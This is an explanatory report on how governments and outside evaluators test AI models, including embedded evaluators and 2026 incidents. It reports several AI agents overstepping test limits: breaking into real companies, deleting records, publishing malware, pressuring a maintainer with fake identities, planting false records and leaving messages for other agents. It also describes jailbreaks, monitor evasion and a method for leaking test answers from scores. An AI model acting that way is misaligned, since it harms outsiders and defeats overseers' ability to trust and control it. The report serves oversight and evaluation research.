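A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a benchmark might test a model that reads patients' notes and flags those that suggest a dangerous infection. Half the notes come from infected patients and half from uninfected patients, and the model is right about 90% of each group. A hospital then runs the model on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the infection. The model flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so only one flag in 12 is correct and staff would soon start to ignore its flags.

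A bank looking for fraudulent payments might accept 11 false alarms for every fraud it stops if it can resolve each one with a text message to the customer. A hospital might find the same ratio unacceptable if each false alarm leads to a blood test and a course of antibiotics. A benchmark score can't show whether an error rate is acceptable, because that depends on the consequences of a mistake for the organisation.

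The software around the model can also fail. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems creates more places where something can go wrong. For example, a model may write an accurate summary of a record that a hospital's software fetched for the wrong patient.

Evaluators therefore need material from the organisations that use AI, but these organisations have good reasons not to share it. Patients expect privacy, and a bank that published its fraud cases would help fraudsters. Public bodies have tried several incentives to get organisations to share.

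### The NIST consortium

NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium through a notice in the Federal Register (2023). It received more than 600 letters of interest, and the consortium had over 200 members by 8 February 2024. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing move away from safety, although NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

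The consortium's name may have changed again since the presidential order that replaced "AI" with "SI". ExecutiveGov called it the "NIST SI Consortium" in October, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* still used "NIST AI Consortium" in November.

Members normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations may join but individuals may not, and the agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally. NIST screens applicants and selects them in the order it receives their complete letters. This order is fair, but it favours organisations with staff who watch for federal notices, and a busy hospital may have no such staff.

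Six task groups do the work. Besides the group preparing "zero drafts" of testing standards and the one on chemical and biological security, NIST lists groups that will:

- identify gaps in the science of evaluation;
- write templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- develop tools for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI;
- work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models.

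Only the last of these is aimed at a specific user, the intelligence analyst. The others mostly develop methods that a hospital or bank could later apply to its own data. Another group, "Task Group 8", covers AI agents, but its status is unclear. ExecutiveGov reported in October that the group's members had commented on the government's practices for AI incidents, while MeriTalk reported a month later that NIST still planned to convene it.

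NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. A bank that joins can influence how others test AI, but the consortium won't tell it which model to buy. The rule makes sense because the group includes rival sellers. If NIST ranked their products, each seller would have a reason to argue for the tasks its own models did best.

NIST also limits members' public comments about the consortium to a short prepared statement, which includes the rule on commercial products. Members can repost NIST's announcements but must clear opinion articles with NIST first. These limits stop companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement. They also make it hard for members to tell anyone that a task group is achieving nothing, which matters more because NIST had not shared records of the consortium's earlier work.

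### Singapore's matched pilot

A company can avoid sharing its records with hundreds of members by working with a single tester. Singapore tried this in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They matched 17 organisations already using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from ten industries and from Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

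The firms tested whole applications, including the data and software connected to the model. This let them look for faults like the misplaced patient record, which a test of the model alone would miss. The organisers published their findings and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025.

EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported that the pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This finding benefits firms that sell expert testing, and IMDA had listed growth in the market for such testing among the pilot's aims. But the hospital example also suggests that experts are needed, since somebody has to decide how many false alarms are too many. If the finding is right, tests of this kind will remain slow and expensive.

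Another drawback of matching, for an AI institute, is that 17 tests of 17 different applications do not show which underlying model is better or more dangerous. Others can reuse mainly the method. IMDA drew on the pilot for a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit at first covered four risks: hallucination (made-up facts), undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to deliberate attack. A hospital worried about false alarms would still have to write its own test.

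OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's successor, launched in July 2025, as an ongoing scheme that still matches companies with testers.

### The government as a user

A government can also test AI on its own work. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI models before choosing which to buy. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that USAi opened in August 2025, that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of that year.

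The US centre signed its memorandum with GSA on 18 March 2026. Under the agreement, described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre helps GSA and other agencies develop methods for testing performance, security and functionality in the work USAi users do. The two bodies will also produce guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. GSA says the centre will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks.

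The advantage is that the people trying the model will also use it. An official who handles benefit claims can tell whether a summary has left out a fact that decides a case. But the announcements are about the centre helping GSA. Neither mentions the centre receiving agencies' records or tasks for its own evaluations, and neither includes a commitment to publish results. GSA also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, so it may not welcome test results that give them reason to wait.

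USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of use, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi*. An agency that pays for every query has a reason to stop testing after a few queries. GSA could reduce this problem by running common tests once for all agencies. That would fit its stated aim of handling acquisition and testing issues for them, which an official described in Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026).

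### Test data that developers never see

Sequestered test data is material that an evaluator keeps secret from developers so that they cannot train on it. NIST's testbed for such data, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), opened in July 2026. It tests individual models, and one of NIST's divisions runs it separately from the consortium.

NIST's road map for the programme (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot get and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST holds the data, runs the tests and publishes the scores.

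According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, NIST will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive government material that is not secret. But the road map lists sufficient security for data in that category as a feature of the finished programme, so a hospital would want to know which protections already exist for its records.

AITE started with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic data and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies.

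In the genetic test, for example, the model receives a picture of a small region of the genome and a description of the genetic variants supposedly found there. It must decide whether the description is entirely correct. NIST (2026) compares the model's decisions with answers that experts have confirmed, then averages the share of wrong descriptions it accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects. A model that always gave the same answer or guessed at random would score 0.5.

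The first model scored 0.56, with a margin of error of about 0.01, according to NIST's *AITE Test Results*. This is slightly worse than random guessing, and reversing all the model's answers would have improved its score to 0.44. The model is an unnamed example, so the result doesn't show how well the best models perform. It also can't be used to estimate how often a model would err in everyday laboratory work, because NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome.

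Keeping test data secret prevents developers from training models on the answers, but it does not make a test resemble real work. In the programme's early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can add them. That will favour questions with clear answers over the messier problems of a place like a hospital ward. NIST warns that models may perform quite differently on new data and tasks.

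### What leaks when a model is tested

If a closed model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can usually read the test questions. It does not receive the answer key, but its staff could work out many of the answers and train the next model on them. NIST's statement that the test data will not be used for training would then depend on the developer's promise not to keep the data.

NIST accepts any model that works with its interface, but the FAQ does not specify where closed models run. For the older ARIA programme, NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* covers both software and access credentials, so NIST has at least prepared to run some models itself. A secure enclave like the one in OpenMined's pilot with Google DeepMind would hide the test questions when closed models are evaluated.

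Scores can leak information too. If half of the 10,000 genetic descriptions are correct, changing one answer moves the average error rate by 0.0001 (half of 1/5,000), which is visible because NIST publishes this score to four decimal places. A developer could submit the same model twice with one answer reversed and see from the change in score which answer was right. Reversing a group of answers would reveal how many of them had been right. NIST could make this much harder by limiting repeat submissions and publishing only two decimal places, since further digits aren't useful when the margin of error is 0.01.

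An evaluator can also check for leaks by holding back part of the data. It might send 5,000 questions to a developer's servers this year and keep the other 5,000 for the next model. If that model gets 20% of the old questions and 35% of the new ones wrong, and the two halves are equally difficult, the developer has probably trained on the old ones.

### A supplier with a model to sell

Keeping test questions secret from a developer does not help if the developer provided them. For example, an insurer that sells an AI model for handling claims could give NIST 2,000 old claims, each with a decision on whether the policy covered it, and then enter its model in the test. NIST's road map opens both tracks to anyone who follows the rules and does not bar data providers from submitting models. A similar problem arises outside NIST. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark used to compare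 OpenAI's models with others.

The insurer can see the test claims, but its rivals can't. Even if the insurer keeps the claims out of training, its model may have an advantage. Suppose its model gets 92% of 2,000 claims right and a rival model gets 88%. In 120 of the claims the policy is ambiguous, and the insurer's staff followed a house rule that its model has learned from other claims. The rival model follows the usual reading in the trade, so NIST marks it wrong on all 120. On the remaining 1,880 claims, the insurer's model gets 1,720 right (91.5%) and the rival model gets 1,760 (93.6%). The rival model ranks second, although it would probably be the better choice for any other insurer.

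Refusing the data would be a mistake, because some of the companies with the most realistic tasks also build AI. The insurance claims are still useful for comparing models that the insurer did not make, especially if outside experts review the ambiguous cases. But the insurer should not choose the scoring rule alone, since it could pick one that suits its product. It should also get no more detail about its rivals' mistakes than they get about its own.

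NIST could then rank each model only on data that its developer did not supply. Every model would still be ranked if several insurers supplied claims. If only one did, that insurer's model would go unranked, but the insurer would still learn which of the other models handles its claims best, which is what NIST offers data providers.

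## Evaluators outside government

An insurer can give NIST insurance claims to build a test from, but it can't find out why a model misbehaved on its developer's own computers. Some of that work has gone to people who work for neither a government nor an AI developer. Their main advantage is that they can usually publish what they find, but developers tend to ask them to give up more of that freedom as they get closer access to an unreleased model.

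### Who takes part, and with what access

Universities have specialists whom no institute could keep on staff, such as Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems for Epoch's benchmark. Universities also develop methods that other evaluators adopt. Most academic evaluators test public products or open-weight models, sometimes with free credits from a developer's researcher programme. OpenAI's programme has offered up to 1,000 dollars, which would cover three attempts if each reached Epoch's limit of 300 dollars.

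Institutes also fund academics. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project. A grant can pay for testing, but it doesn't oblige any developer to give the grantee access to an unreleased model.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get much deeper access. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on evidence including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find gaps in the company's argument, but is less likely to find a problem that the company's staff have missed, because the reviewer relies mostly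 on what they wrote or said.

Clients decide what access commercial testers get and, normally, who sees the results. Developers hire individual specialists on similar terms for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave before its release. A virologist under contract may use a version of the model that her university colleagues never see, but she may need the developer's permission to write about it.

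Civil society groups rarely get access to more than the public version of an AI product, but they know who gets hurt. For example, an adviser who helps people appeal against benefit decisions knows which small error in a letter can cost someone a month's rent, and she could turn it into a test question that few AI researchers would think of.

### Testing without permission

Anyone can test a public product by opening an account. But terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher looking for jailbreaks violates them. Her activity also looks like an attacker's in the developer's automatic monitoring. The developer may close her account, and in principle it could sue her for breach of contract or under American laws against computer intrusion.

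Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the risk of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages research in the public interest. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both promises, because a developer that has agreed not to sue could still end an experiment by suspending the researcher's account.

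Criminals can call themselves researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants. They also suggested that anyone who lost an account should have a way to appeal. Vetting would probably work well for academics but less well for hobbyists without an institution, who may be just as good at finding jailbreaks. A developer's promise also can't protect a researcher from being sued by someone else, such as the owner of a website that the agent she is testing breaks into.

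Developers have partly adopted the proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research". In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt.

Developers also pay bounties. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse, but it chose who could take part and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A bounty like this helps the developer fix its product, but the public learns very little from it, and it gives nobody a reason to look for harms that the developer hasn't listed.

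Many reports of flaws reach only one company. In a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for such reports and a centre that would pass them to every affected developer. An attack developed against one model often works on others, so such a centre might do more good than larger bounties.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR set out what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, METR's questions included which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

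OpenAI agreed to something much smaller, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, answers seven questions that the three had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. The questions included which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

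The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which greatly improved their evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was bound to contain intrusions and might have missed what the other agents were doing, but the investigators would have had to trust it if they had stopped after two days. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' shared message board. The investigators took 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

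The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used roughly $400,000 in free credits to analyse the transcripts. But they could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that the agents had planted, and the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering.

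Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. With more time, they could have read more of the transcripts themselves. They could also have had another company's model check the work if OpenAI had given it access to the transcripts.

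Several of METR's larger questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat. The account of one week in July is detailed, but it gives readers little to help them judge whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

The terms of publication were better than the scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the agreement, but the investigators could state at the top of the report whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that nothing important was missing apart from what they had marked in the text. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

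That same summer, the two non-profits tried deeper access on weaker terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They could see code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that had to stay in the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could again redact sensitive information, but this time the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the omitted material would change its conclusions.

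### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has standing access inside a developer, so it does not have to negotiate a new visit after each incident. Testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because models can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two other reasons. A misaligned model could do damage while the developer is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

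Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Under his proposal, they would have the same access as an employee, check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised his company would do the same.

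Anthropic named its first partner six days later. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture would assess the alignment of Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. The company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On the same day, more than 100 researchers called for such evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of developers' money and business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

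By 15 October, a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Its reports should show how closely its access resembles an employee's, if METR describes the limits on what it could see as carefully as it did after the OpenAI investigation. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

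OpenAI's programme had a rougher start. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they had been dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily establish who is right. But if employees fear for their jobs, an evaluator will learn less from them, even if her contract lets her interview anyone.

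On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will make one assessment of alignment and one of monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
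- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it discovers.

Depending on the task, the evaluators may see training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. This is much more access than most earlier outside tests allowed, and the work lasts longer. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right would have helped the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed the monitoring system.

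Access to people is much narrower. Apollo's staff may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

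An approved list may be enough for an evaluator who needs a dataset explained, but it works badly for an engineer who thinks her manager has ignored a fault, because she can't tell the evaluator without the company finding out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to hear a colleague's worries.

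Amodei (2026) now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, as one of five elements of the legislation he proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law could specify which staff evaluators may talk to and what they may publish, so that they would not have to negotiate these rights with the companies they are about to examine.

### The auditor in the White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its promise of an independent auditor or evaluator covers companies that had not made pledges like Amodei's or Altman's.

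Checking a company's controls is a smaller job than monitoring its models throughout development, and an auditor could arguably do it in one visit a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. If a developer claimed, for instance, that its monitors would catch any agent that tried to disable them, the evaluator would try to build an agent that could disable them without being caught. An auditor who worked this way under the accord would test whether the controls are good enough as well as whether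 they are on.

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement does not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and he worries that the company is retreating from it. If he is right, the accord may have improved outside scrutiny of companies that had promised nothing, but given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

### Who decides which harms to test

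Most of the work inside OpenAI concerns models that deceive or escape control. People who worry about other harms usually contribute later, when a public body asks for comments on a draft. NIST published draft guidelines on the misuse of advanced models in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. Its second draft, in January 2025, added detail on how to evaluate models and covered open models more fully. So the comments changed the guidance, but NIST had chosen misuse as the subject before anyone outside could comment.

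Early consultation does not guarantee influence either. The drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice involved nearly 1,000 participants, including civil society groups. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third draft made assessing that risk optional, and rights groups objected. The final Code requires signatories always to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination.

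Participants had more influence in a red-teaming exercise that Singapore's IMDA ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. People from nine Asian countries tried to make four language models produce stereotypes about their own cultures, in English and in local languages. They wrote the prompts themselves, using knowledge of local insults and prejudices that an AI laboratory in California would have struggled to match.

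There is a reasonable case for leaving such decisions to expert bodies. An institute with three weeks to test whether a model gives help with weapons has no time for a public meeting and has to keep its test questions secret. Open consultations also favour groups that can pay someone to write a submission, and these groups may ask for tests that nobody knows how to score reliably.

These are good reasons to let experts write the questions and run the tests, but weaker reasons to let them choose which harms to test for, because that choice depends on what people value as well as on what testers can measure. AISI followed a ministerial decision about priorities when it dropped bias from its focus in February 2025, and no experiment could have shown whether bias matters less than cybercrime.

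An institute could ask for views on its list of harms once a year, when no launch date is pressing, without revealing any test questions. It could pay a small panel of people from the groups most affected, so the outcome would depend less on who can afford to respond. The experts could still reject a test that would give unreliable results, provided they published their reasons.

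## What partnerships have delivered, and what they have cost

A partnership between a developer and an outside evaluator has delivered a benefit if it led someone to find, fix or decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Signing an agreement or completing a test is not a benefit in itself.

The most convincing evidence that a partnership has produced results is a documented change to a model or its safeguards that followed from a particular finding, but this is also the hardest evidence to find. Developers know best what they fixed, but they choose which fixes to disclose. When an institute publishes a result, it shows that a problem existed, not that anyone acted on it.

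### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025

Both companies published accounts of their work with the American and British institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains the most specific finding. The US centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The centre's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way past those protections, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

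This is probably a real benefit, because the centre attacked the version already on sale, which means OpenAI's own checks had missed the flaws. Another researcher might have found them eventually, but a criminal might have found them too. A less persistent tester could also have dismissed them as harmless.

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, enforce its rules differently or retrain its filters. OpenAI gives no severity ratings or repair times for these reports, so the repair time of one business day applies only to the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

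AISI's testers also had help that a typical attacker would not have. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find without this help. Those failures are therefore less urgent, though a thief or a former employee might have some of the same information.

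Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several types of attack that got past the company's filters, but gives no total, severity ratings or repair times. One attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. A redesign is more useful than a single fix if it also stops similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. The institutes found weaknesses both before and after release, but Anthropic does not say at which stage they found most of them.

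The institutes' statements add almost nothing to the developers' accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The public record of this work therefore comes almost entirely from the developers. Although they had no reason to invent serious security flaws in their products, they had a reason to leave out any that took months to fix.

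Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic now uses the filter and says early data suggests it works well. The company would have struggled to build it alone, because much of the knowledge about which nuclear questions are dangerous is classified.

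### Findings and releases in 2026

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 connects a finding to a release more closely. Its testers developed the universal jailbreak described earlier in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Since the original attack took six hours to build, another day or two of testing might have shown whether it did.

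The security company Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the ones AISI reported before releasing the model, according to Penligent. Such fixes slow attackers down, but if testers find a new jailbreak in every round, there are probably more to find.

Non-profit evaluators have also found faults that companies missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

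It is harder to show that AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra changed anything. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases the model went beyond its task even when its instructions stated the limits explicitly. OpenAI included independent findings of this kind in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards before release, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes them to the model's "Critical" rating, which the company based on its own evidence and evaluations.

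The public record supports the claim that institutes' findings have led developers to repair safeguards, sometimes before release. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a release because of an institute's finding. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 didn't postpone a release either, since both models were already out. This is weak evidence that no developer has ever postponed a release over a finding, because a developer can quietly move a date it hasn't announced.

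### Staff time, delay and security

OpenAI's staff met with AISI's staff about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special configurations for AISI's tests. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the institutes during critical periods. Neither company has said how many hours this took. Some of the work would have been necessary anyway, because without AISI the companies' engineers would have had to find weak safeguards themselves before fixing them.

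A postponed launch would cost a developer sales, but the amount can't be estimated without a documented case. Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted model Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The company did not say that the vendor was an evaluator, but an evaluator with its own login creates the same kind of vulnerability, and may be using a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

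### Tests that reached real organisations

The most serious harm was to people who had not agreed to take part. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations during tests run with Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for developers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also acted against outsiders in the AISI test mentioned earlier.

In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular's environments were supposed to be offline, and the prompts described them as offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

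| Who ran the test environment | Model | What the model did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database |
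| Irregular | An Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Irregular | An OpenAI model | Broke into a real website that shared its fictional target's name |
| Irregular | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness at a company Meta has not named |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press its maintainer |
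| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Used a login token that another agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services |

The details come mainly from the developers and AISI. Meta has published much less than the others and, according to ComplexDiscovery, has not confirmed a press report that its model also altered the victim's systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude attacked real organisations. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see several such failures. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

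Anthropic's first search missed the January case involving Opus 4.6. The company found the relevant transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The discovery counts as a benefit of partnership even under a strict definition, because the company's own search had already failed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

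The agents' unsanctioned activity at AISI lasted from 25 to 28 July. The counts in AISI's *Incident Report* imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Those rates are poor predictors of how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions that later agents found and used.

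AISI identified no resulting harm, largely because the project's maintainer refused the code. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the alert came from general monitoring, and nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. AISI describes its work as surfacing such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", which overstates how controlled the test was, since its agents had been contacting strangers. The finding is still valuable because AISI had never seen a model deceive real people so clearly without specific prompting.

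### Who was responsible

The developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. It told the Israeli news site CTech that it normally checks fictional names against real ones but had missed this overlap. It also pointed out that the models had received internal addresses for the fictional target. In most runs the models used those addresses, but in a handful they went to the real website without being told to.

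Irregular's own review, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, did not end the dispute. The company argued that the cases were not materially separate because they had the same cause, and it gave no total number of cases. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He is right, at least from the victims' point of view, because each has a separate break-in to clean up. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether the fault had affected its other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) noted that Irregular's website lists Google among its customers.

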